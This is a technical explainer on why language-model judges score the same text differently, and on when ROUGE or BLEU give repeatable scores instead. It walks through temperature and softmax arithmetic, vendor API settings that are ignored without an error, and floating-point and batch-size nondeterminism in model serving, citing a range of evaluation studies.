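# Why language-model judges give the same text different scores, and when to use ROUGE or BLEU instead

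## Judges, reference texts and repeatable scores

Evaluating generated text means scoring writing that a machine has produced, such as a translation, a news summary or a chatbot's reply to a customer. Human ratings remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use two kinds of automatic scoring. An overlap metric counts the words that the output shares with a trusted reference text. The best-known examples are BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004). A judge is a language model that receives the output and some instructions, then returns a score or picks the better of two outputs.

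A language-model judge may give the same text a different score on a second run, even with the same instructions. ROUGE gives the same score each time because it calculates scores differently.

### Counting shared words

The reference is the trusted text, usually written by a person. Suppose a customer asks what happened to a refund, and the reference is "the refund was approved on 3 May". One system writes output A, "the refund was not approved on 3 May". Another writes output B, "on 3 May the company agreed to pay the money back". Output A is wrong and output B is right, but A contains every word of the reference in order and adds only "not", while B shares little with the reference beyond the date.

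An overlap metric compares only the wording of two texts. The software splits both into words, counts the single words and short runs of words that appear in both, and turns the counts into a score by a fixed formula. *ROUGE* (2004), short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, counts the word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with summaries written by people. BLEU does something similar for translations. The procedure isn't random, so the same software with the same settings gives the same result every time. It also ignores meaning, which puts output B at a disadvantage.

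### How a language model produces a score

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts these numbers into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds. Chance can affect which token is picked, and a setting called temperature controls how much.

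A judge is an ordinary language model responding to a particular prompt. For example, the prompt in *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduces a summary of a news article, defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, lists some evaluation steps, supplies the article and the summary, and ends with a form that has a blank after the word "Coherence". The model fills in the blank with a token, the score, and had some probability of generating a different one.

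In Liu and colleagues' worked example, the article said the footballer Andros Townsend came on with seven minutes left, but the summary said it was Paul Merson, who had criticised him. The model gave some probability to more than one score, and the probability-weighted average was 2.59. A single run would have returned a whole number such as 2 or 3, because models usually write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers ran it 20 times on each summary and estimated the probabilities from the variation in scores, which is a problem for other users of judges.

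The form of the verdict can vary too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a judge that grades a single answer and a judge that compares two answers and may declare a tie. In the refund case, the first would give output A a mark out of 5 or 10, and the second would receive A and B together and name the better one. A third form is a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether the message confirms that the company approved the refund and whether it gives the date as 3 May. The score is the number of yes answers, and output A should fail the first question. The simplest checklist has one question, as in the SummaC benchmark, which requires only a label of "consistent" or "inconsistent" for each summary. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used this benchmark to test judges in *Rating Roulette*. For translations, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) used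 a more elaborate prompt in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, instructing the model to find the errors and rate how severe each one is.

Comparing every pair of systems takes many judgments, since 20 systems make 190 pairs for each question. Grading one answer at a time takes fewer, but it can miss small differences, and the marks are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts do when the judge model changes. A pairwise verdict can also look more certain than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of good answers. When the models marked the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the marks within a pair differed on average by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but the same models still picked winners when prompted to choose.

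A judge can work without a reference, which is much of its appeal, but a user can still put one in the prompt. In the MT-Bench study, the judge failed on 14 of 20 mathematics cases with the default prompt, but on only 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. The judge model had written that reference itself by solving the problem separately beforehand. Without it, the judge had often repeated mistakes from the candidates' answers.

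### From BLEU to judges

For about twenty years, overlap metrics did most of the automatic scoring. Learned metrics such as BERTScore, which use a fixed trained model to compare meanings, came later. Scoring against references worked well for translation, where a test set can offer several good references for each sentence. It worked less well for summaries, because two sound summaries of one article may share few words, and Larionov and colleagues note that ROUGE also struggles with factual consistency. It worked much worse for chatbots, because an open-ended question has no single correct answer to write down in advance, and collecting references for every new task costs money.

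Two papers from 2023 made language-model judges a standard alternative to ROUGE and BLEU. *G-EVAL* tested GPT-4 on summaries and dialogue and found that its scores followed human ratings more closely than ROUGE or BLEU scores did. The MT-Bench paper set 80 two-turn questions to six chat models and collected around 3,000 votes from 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. A judge can also write an explanation alongside its score.

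Developers adopted language-model judges quickly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite hundreds of documented deployments in working products. Developers also use judges to label data and to supply the reward signal when they train other models, so an unstable score can affect the next model as well as a results table. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that enthusiasm for judges outpaced efforts to check them. Their title names two separate concerns, validity and reliability.

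### Repeatable, reproducible, valid

The international vocabulary of measurement, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a *repeatability condition of measurement*, in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. By this standard, a judge's score is repeatable if the same team with the same setup gets the same score again. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), includes the qualification "with stated precision", so two runs need not match exactly. A judge whose average score varies by a tenth of a point is repeatable to within a tenth of a point, provided that somebody has measured and reported the variation.

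Reproducibility is a harder requirement to meet, because another team, or the same team later, must get the same score. Under JCGM's definition, the locations, operators and measuring systems may all differ, and whoever specifies the test should list what changed and what did not. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) uses the word more narrowly, for a different team with the same experimental setup. ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" that year, so older computing papers may use the words the other way round. Reproducibility over time matters particularly for judges, because many teams use a judge over the internet, through a company that may have changed the model or the machines it runs on since they last used it.

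Validity, as distinct from reliability, is how far a score tracks the quality the team wants to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026) counts a judge's measurement as valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of a carefully defined concept. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability by making repeated runs disagree, while systematic error reduces validity by pushing every run in the same direction. Rerunning the judge does not reveal systematic error.

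A measurement can be repeatable without being accurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer "welded to a fixed reading". It shows 20 degrees in both the freezer and the oven, no matter who reads it or when, so its reading is perfectly repeatable but wrong nearly everywhere.

A judge that always chose whichever answer came first would agree with itself on every run. Norman and colleagues found milder cases of this among the 21 judges they tested. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, where 1 is perfect. But when each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time, the first position's share of wins differed from one half by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini.

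Chen and colleagues went looking for the same failure from another side. They edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording, and a good judge should ignore those. Others were small but changed whether the claim went beyond its evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits did so. Across seven judges, set so that each ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits, the verdict stayed put after 94.5% of harmless edits on average. It moved after only 31.9% of the edits that should have moved it. The refund outputs have the same structure in miniature: a one-word edit makes A false, while B rewrites the whole sentence and stays true. (The 31.9% should not be read as a rate for missing the word "not", which is a far blunter change than the ones Chen and colleagues tested.)

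A better model does not necessarily help, because the fault may lie in the question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of several AI agents working together, in which the researchers wanted to count the falsehoods that an agent asserted. The judge's task was to flag any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake had the mistake counted against it. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the same way. The error was also more common under one of the conditions that the study was comparing, so it biased the comparison instead of only adding noise.

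Repeatability guarantees very little by itself, but it is still necessary. If a judge gives the same text a 2 on one run and a 4 on the next, at least one of those scores is wrong, and a team that ran the judge only once can't tell whether its score is wrong.

### Keeping the text still

A score can change between runs even when the judge is consistent. Suppose a company puts a set of questions to its support chatbot on Monday and has a judge mark the replies. It repeats the process on Tuesday, and the average mark falls from 4.3 to 4.1. The chatbot is also a language model, so it may have written worse replies on Tuesday, in which case the lower average is correct. Or the replies may have been identical and the judge marked them differently. The two averages alone are not enough to tell which happened.

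The remedy is to generate the texts once, save them, and rescore the saved copies, called frozen outputs. If their scores change, the cause is the judge or its setup, since nothing else could have changed.

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available models judge the same saved texts three times, with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge chooses between two conversations or declares a tie, the most consistent of the three models, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

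Even when the texts are fixed, however, other conditions can change a judge's verdict. Yagubyan also used fixed answers and ran each comparison 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. But those runs shuffled the order of the answers and used a temperature of 1, so the 13.6% combines the effects of random token sampling and answer position. Yagubyan's own definition of a consistent judge requires the order to stay fixed. For the refund case, a clean test would rerun the judge with output A, output B, the reference, the prompt and their order all identical, letter for letter.

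## What the temperature setting does to a judge's score

A judge's score can change even when the texts, their order and the prompt stay the same, because software picks each token by a weighted random draw. Temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. Teams often lower it to 0.2 or 0 to stop the scores changing, but how well this works depends on how close the model was to giving a different score. Several of the newest models don't let users change the temperature.

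### From logits to a score

A token's logit is the raw number that the model gives it, before software turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula. If token i has the logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

where n is the size of the vocabulary and exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two tokens the sum cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities is exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their logits. So a lower temperature has the same effect as a wider gap.

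Suppose a judge is rating output B, the correct reply about the refund, on a scale from 1 to 5. The logit for "4" is 0.1 higher than the logit for "3", and the other three scores have logits so low that they hardly matter. At T = 1, "4" is exp(0.1), or about 1.105, times as likely as "3", which gives it a probability of 52.5%. At T = 0.2, dividing by the temperature raises the gap from 0.1 to 0.5, and the probability rises to 62%. At T = 0.1 it reaches 73%, so the judge would still return a 3 in more than a quarter of its runs at a temperature that a user might think of as nearly deterministic.

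For a text where "4" leads by 2 instead of 0.1, the probability of "4" is 88% at T = 1 and above 99.99% at T = 0.2.

| Temperature | Chance of "4", gap 0.1 | Chance that two runs differ, gap 0.1 | Chance of "4", gap 2 | Chance that two runs differ, gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50% | 88% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 47% | 99.995% | 0.009% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 39% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 nearly eliminates disagreement on the clear case but barely reduces it on the near tie. Lowering it further only shrinks the gap at which disagreement returns. At T = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 produces almost no disagreement, but with a gap of 0.01 the judge again gives the more likely score only 73% of the time.

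The formula divides by T, so software can't apply it at T = 0. Instead of drawing a token, it takes the one with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Google's *Content generation parameters* describes temperature 0 this way but warns that a small amount of variation is still possible. An older reference for the programming interface (API) to Anthropic's Claude models gave the same warning. The remaining variation comes from small numerical differences in how servers compute the logits. Without those differences, output B would get a 4 on every run.

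That 4 is repeatable, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. Averaged over many runs, the judge's score for output B would be about 3.5 at T = 1, 3.6 at T = 0.2, 3.7 at T = 0.1 and exactly 4 under greedy decoding. Temperature changes the expected score as well as the spread around it. Two teams could score the same frozen outputs with the same judge and prompt and report different averages only because they chose different temperatures. The probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues used would keep the information that greedy decoding discards, giving output B a score of about 3.5.

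Two related settings restrict which tokens the judge can sample. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p adds tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.5 would make the judge return 4 for output B every time, since "4" already has a probability of 52.5%. A top-p of 0.9 would keep both scores possible. AWS's *Request and Response* says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept a temperature or a top-p, but not both.

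### Reasoning before the score

When a judge explains its reasoning before giving a score, chance can change the result at every token of the explanation, whereas a judge that outputs only a number has one place where this can happen. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so once two runs differ by a word, every later logit can change, including the logits for the score.

For output B, one run's explanation might begin with the matching date and the promise to pay, and "4" would then be by far the most probable score. Another run's explanation might begin by noting that the reply never uses the word "refund", which would put "3" ahead by just as much. Each run would look like a clear case to someone who saw only the probabilities at the score token, because the near tie came earlier, at the word where the two explanations diverged.

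If a 200-token explanation contains ten points like the one in the table, each with a gap of 0.1, two runs at a temperature of 0.2 choose the same token at any one of those points 53% of the time. They agree at all ten less than 0.2% of the time, so the two explanations will almost never match word for word. Most of the differences will be harmless, such as "agreed" in place of "promised". Finding out how many change the score for a given judge requires repeated runs, because the formula can't predict it. A careful explanation could even make scores steadier if it reaches the same conclusion through different wordings.

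If the prompt asks for the score before the explanation, the explanation can't affect the score. Random sampling can then change the score only at the point where the model writes it, but the judge also loses whatever the reasoning would have contributed.

Asking for only a number used to be enough to make a judge generate a single token. Many current models are reasoning models, which generate reasoning text before the visible answer even when told to give only a number. A user may see only a "4" and not the several hundred tokens that came before it.

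### Which models still accept a temperature

The companies that sell access to these models have been withdrawing the temperature setting, mostly for reasoning models. OpenAI gives its rules in two developer guides, *Using GPT-5.4* and *Using GPT-6*. Anthropic and Google publish theirs in guides for developers moving from older models.

| Model | What happens to a temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Works only with reasoning effort "none", which is their default; otherwise the request fails |
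| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | The request fails |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Available only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because neither model offers "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Claude Sonnet 5 | The request fails unless the value is the default |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The API ignores the setting and returns no error |
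| Gemini 4 models | Google instructs developers to remove the setting |

Reasoning effort is OpenAI's control for how many reasoning tokens a model generates before it responds. Setting it to "none" allows a one-token judge and a temperature setting again, but loses any benefit from the reasoning. The default is "none" for GPT-5.4 and "medium" for GPT-6.1 Terra, so a user who switches a judge from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.1 Terra has to change it back to "none" before setting a temperature.

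OpenAI also returns log probabilities, which give the model's probabilities for the likeliest tokens, only when reasoning is off. With reasoning on, a single run doesn't show whether "4" led the next likeliest score by 0.1 or by 2. The user has to run the judge repeatedly and count the scores, as Liu and colleagues had to do with GPT-4.

Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models with a 400 (bad request) error. It also says that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Its older reference gave the default temperature as 1.0. If that still holds, the top row of the first table applies to a judge built on these models. At that setting, a near tie is close to a coin toss, and even with a gap of 2, about a fifth of pairs of runs disagree.

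Reasoning is also harder to avoid on the newer Claude models. Claude Opus 5 lets a user turn it off only if the effort setting is "high" or below. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 always reasons, and a request to disable reasoning fails. By default the API returns the reasoning as empty blocks, so someone who prompts Opus 5.5 for a single digit sees only the digit. The reasoning still appears in the bill, because Anthropic charges for reasoning tokens as output even when it doesn't return their text.

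Some older Claude models still let users change the temperature. AWS lists two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is apparently another, because Anthropic's *Release notes* from autumn 2026 describe how one feature behaves when a request to that model sets a non-default temperature.

Google's approach is gentler but may be worse for someone running a judge, because the API can ignore a setting without returning an error. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026. The API ignores them on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although Google said that later generations of models would return an error. It is less clear what happens on Gemini 4. Google lists temperature among the settings to remove but, unlike for some others on the list, doesn't mention an error. The database company Neon, whose gateway passes requests on to Google's models, lists Gemini 4 Argon as supporting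 temperature on one of its endpoints but not on another. Even if a Gemini 4 request succeeds, temperature may have no effect.

Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules for the task instead of a temperature setting. A judge's rules could include giving a 4 to a correct reply that never uses the customer's word "refund". For output B, such a rule can widen the gap between "4" and "3" in the formula. But the judge still draws its score at random, and the next text may produce a near tie that the rules don't cover.

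### Settings that disappear without an error

If software drops the temperature setting and the request still succeeds, the team will report "temperature 0" without knowing that the setting was never applied. This is more damaging than a failed request, which at least alerts the user.

Many teams reach models through a service that offers one interface to several companies' models and translates each request, and such a service can ignore the temperature setting. OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and does the same for Claude Opus 4.7. The same request sent straight to Anthropic with a temperature of 0 would fail. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its own reasoning effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, so a team that lowered the effort to keep its judge's explanations short would have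 seen no error and no change.

The version of the intermediary matters too. LiteLLM, a widely used translation layer, applied its special handling for OpenAI's reasoning models only to model names beginning with "gpt-5", so users needed a newer release to get the correct handling for GPT-6 Astra.

A provider can change a setting's effect without any change in the user's code. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically routed requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A team that used the older model as a judge at temperature 0 now gets its scores from a different model, which ignores the temperature setting.

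The second kind of failure happens in the user's own software, before it sends the request. Programmers often check whether a user has supplied a setting by testing whether its value counts as true. In Python, 0 counts as false, so the check treats a deliberate 0 as a blank. Agno, which makes a framework for building AI agents, found this fault in its code for calling Claude through Anthropic, AWS and Google's Vertex AI. The code dropped an explicit 0, so Claude used the API's default, near 1.0. Agno's fix tests whether the value is missing instead of whether it counts as true.

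The fault gave users who asked for a temperature of 0 roughly 1 instead, although a setting of 0.1 worked correctly. For a text where "4" leads by 2, a team that set 0 would expect the same score every time but get a different one in about one run in eight. Agno describes the repaired setting as producing "deterministic output", a stronger claim than Anthropic has ever made. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later, the repair should also turn a silent failure into a visible one, because the API rejects the 0 it now receives.

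To find these faults, a team can log the request as it leaves the user's machine and see whether the 0 is still there. This catches a fault like Agno's, but not an intermediary that removes the setting afterwards. To check for that, the team can send the same request directly to the model's maker. If the direct request fails and the one through the intermediary succeeds, the intermediary is dropping something. The team can also send an impossible temperature, such as 50. Any API that reads the setting should reject it, so a normal reply suggests that nothing read it.

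The most general check is to pick a prompt with no clear answer, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100, and send it 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the setting works, the replies at 0 should be almost all the same and the replies at 1 should vary. If both sets vary about equally, the setting isn't reaching the model.

A clear-cut prompt is a poor choice for this test. If one answer leads by 2 logits, all 20 replies will match about 8% of the time even at a temperature of 1, and the team could wrongly conclude that its setting of 0 had taken effect. With a gap of 0.1, all 20 would match less than once in 300,000 attempts.

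The name of the model that handled the request and the count of output tokens are also worth saving with every score. Anthropic includes the model name in its replies, and the name can reveal that a request was rerouted if the provider reports it accurately. If a judge returns one digit but the output count is 400 tokens, the model reasoned first, even if the prompt told it not to.

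## Why requests at temperature zero still return different text

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, so a judge that gives output B a 4 should do so every time. But Atıl, Aykent and colleagues note in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* that users of hosted models commonly see different outputs for the same input under settings they expect to be deterministic. The logits vary slightly between requests, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

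Most of the variation comes from other people's requests, which the server processes together with the judge's. These requests can change the judge's score because of how computers add numbers.

### Addition that depends on order

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and record separately where the point goes. The format covers an enormous range of sizes, but the computer has to round after each addition, and what it loses depends on which numbers it adds first. Horace He gives two sums as an example in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI lab published in September 2025:

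(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 falls beyond its last stored digit and is lost. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 survives. He also shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. The exact total was zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers, all close to zero.

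The order of addition is more likely to change the result in formats that keep fewer digits. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the digits, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in two orders. If the computer starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 bits for the digits, both orders give the same total.

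A logit is the result of many layers of such sums, each over a long list of products. Small differences in early layers carry into later ones, so changing the order of addition anywhere can change the final logit.

### Random threads or changing batches

A popular explanation for why the order would change between two identical requests, which Thinking Machines argues against, involves the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most models. A GPU divides its work among many cores. If each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, wrote that he, like many others, had believed this. Yuan and colleagues give the same explanation, in a passage that Thinking Machines quotes.

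Horace He multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results were all identical, down to the last bit. The GPU was using floating-point numbers and many cores at once, so those two things alone can't cause the variation.

Atomic adds would cause it, because the hardware guarantees that every core's contribution reaches the total but not in what order. Programmers can usually avoid them with little loss of speed by giving each core a whole sum to itself, or by cutting a sum into fixed pieces and combining the pieces in a fixed order. The forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits, therefore typically contains no atomic adds. At least one exception is vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, which by default uses atomic adds for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. A team that has adapted its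 own judge this way may therefore have some of the randomness that the popular explanation describes.

A server running an ordinary model computes exactly the same logits if it receives exactly the same set of requests twice. But a judge's request is usually processed with others. To use the hardware efficiently, the server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Mathematically, a request's result shouldn't depend on the rest of its batch, a property called batch invariance. The software that does the matrix arithmetic doesn't preserve this property because it splits sums differently for different batch sizes.

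With a large batch, each core can add up whole rows from start to finish. With a small batch, there are fewer rows than cores, so to keep cores from sitting idle, the software splits each row among several cores and then combines their partial sums. This can change the result even though no core does anything at random. With Yuan and colleagues' three numbers, a single core that starts from 1 gets 1, but if one core holds the 1 while another adds 0.0016 and 0.0027, the combined total is 1.0078.

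He measured the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the problem because its inputs range from −1,000 to 1,000, so large positive and negative products nearly cancel and the rounding errors are large relative to the result. But the difference was the same every time he ran the script, as expected if the order of addition changed in a fixed way.

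Batch size depends on how busy the server is. A judge's request might share the hardware with 3 others late at night and with 40 at noon. The content of the other requests doesn't affect the judge's answer, but their number affects the order in which the server adds values. The whole process is deterministic, but it looks random to users because they can't see or control the load. Servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

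Yuan and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities at the word where two greedy runs began to differ. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two words' logits was therefore 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Consecutive BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would account for the change.

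### One prompt, 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines also tested a full-size model, Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

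All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The split at token 103 explains little of the final variety. The 8 completions that diverged there can account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so the other 992 must have produced at least 72 by splitting at near ties in the remaining 897 tokens.

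The researchers then replaced the matrix arithmetic with a batch-invariant version, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is the strongest evidence for their account, because changing only the order of addition removed all the variation. However, they tested only one prompt on one model, using their own server, and a hosted service may have other sources of variation.

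The test gives some reason to keep a judge's output short, because a judge that generated only a score would have finished long before token 103. But a biographical answer opens with facts the model knows well, while for a judge rating a borderline text, two scores may be almost equally likely at the first token. The test can't show how often that happens.

### Caches, experts, hardware and updates

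The *Troubleshooting and Frequently Asked Questions* page for SGLang, another open-source serving program, also points to changing batches, attributing roughly 95% of the variation at temperature zero to them and the rest to prefix caching. It describes this as the result of an initial investigation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also ranks batch size first, but it draws on the Thinking Machines article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

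Prefix caching matters more for judges than for most uses because a judge's prompt usually begins with the same long instructions, followed by the text to score. A server can save its intermediate results for the instructions and reuse them, which is faster than computing them again. But the server may then process the saved part and the new part in separate blocks. In He's example, the software works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens already cached and 48 new ones. The cached tokens take up three blocks and the new ones two, with one block in each group only partly filled. Processed together, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks. The sums are split at different places, so the logits can differ. The first text that a team scores after a quiet period may therefore be computed differently from the same text scored a minute later.

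Many large models are mixtures of experts, which adds another possible cause. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When scores are close, a small numerical shift can send a token to a different expert, which may change the result by much more than a rounding error. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists load effects in these models among the causes of variation that a user usually can't remove, but it doesn't measure these effects. The best evidence comes from the Feynman test, which used Qwen3-235B, a mixture of experts. Its 1,000 completions all matched once the arithmetic was batch-invariant, so routing added no variation there. If a commercial server limits how many tokens each expert can take from a batch, a busy period could still change the routing, but outsiders can't check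 this.

Hardware and number formats have larger effects. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. When one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered the same maths questions on all 12, its answers diverged at some point for over 90% of the questions in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32.

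Many of those divergences were harmless, but some changed the final answer. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The two models that didn't reason before answering varied by less than 2 points in BF16. Reasoning models write much longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely tokens are often almost tied. Both are disadvantages in a judge that reasons at length before it gives a score.

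These results come from changing the set-up, so they apply most directly to a team that moves its judge to another machine, or to a service that spreads requests over several kinds of machine. They don't measure how much scores would vary on one machine with a steady load. They also can't settle the dispute over threads, because a different batch size or number of GPUs would change the order of addition under either explanation.

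Providers also change their own systems. OpenAI's Chat Completions API returns a code called `system_fingerprint` with replies. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a different code may mean different outputs because of changes on OpenAI's side. OpenAI has said it updates the numerical configuration of its servers perhaps a few times a year. The model's name can stay the same through these updates, so a team that saves only the name would miss them. Hardware and software changes can also affect a judge that a team runs itself. The developers of vLLM promise repeatable results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, and only with special settings.

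### Which tokens are close enough to flip

Under greedy decoding, a shift in the logits changes the text only if it changes which token is likeliest. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared the probabilities directly. They took multiple-choice questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and ran each one 50 times per configuration, each time in a batch with other randomly chosen questions. They then compared the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step, stopping at the first token where any run diverged. The study covered four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, in BF16, on three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei chip.

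About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5%. But of the ten most likely tokens, most have a probability near zero, and those hardly moved at all. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. It was similar across all four models, all four chips, and four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

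The softmax formula explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that logits shifted by about the same amount whatever the token's probability. With two candidate tokens, if the likelier one has probability p, a small change in the gap between their logits changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That multiplier is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same logit change moves the probability about 25 times less at p = 0.99.

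When a probability varies by 5 percentage points around one half, the gap between the two logits varies by about 0.2, which gives a rough size for the disturbance. That is enough to erase the lead of 0.1 that "4" had over "3" for output B, but far too little to erase a lead of 2. A judge that favored "4" by 2 would therefore return a 4 in every batch.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the disturbance will noticeably affect text at temperatures above zero too. For a judge's score, the effect is probably small compared with the random draw. If the batch moved the probability of "4" for output B from 52.5% to 47.5%, two runs at a temperature of 1 would disagree 50.1% of the time, compared with 49.9% without the shift. Under greedy decoding, the same shift would change the score from 4 to 3 every time. Numerical differences therefore matter most to teams that chose temperature zero to avoid variation.

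Another of their suggestions is more useful for judges. Since the disturbance is about the same everywhere, the probabilities from a single run show which scores are at risk of changing. If an API returns log probabilities, a team can flag each text whose top two scores are nearly equally likely, without running the judge again. This works best for a judge that outputs only a score. If the judge writes an explanation first, a near tie in the explanation can change the score without showing up in the score's own probabilities.

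The two studies found opposite effects of batch size. Fu and colleagues tested batches of 2 to 16 and found more variation with larger ones. Yuan and colleagues tested batches of 8 to 32 and found more variation with smaller ones, and they suggested that small batches need more sequential steps, which lets errors build up. Fu and colleagues varied the neighbouring requests on a single GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs, so they weren't measuring quite the same thing. Neither result supports treating a particular batch size as safe.

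### Repeated one-letter answers

Evidence about single-token verdicts comes from multiple-choice tests, where the model answers with one letter, similar to a judge that outputs only a number. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) tested models on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question, asking each question ten times. They cut answers off after three tokens, which prevented reasoning before the letter, and counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same letter at least nine times.

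| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Each figure is the share of questions on which that model was consistent. The first three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the other three have between 50 and 80 billion.

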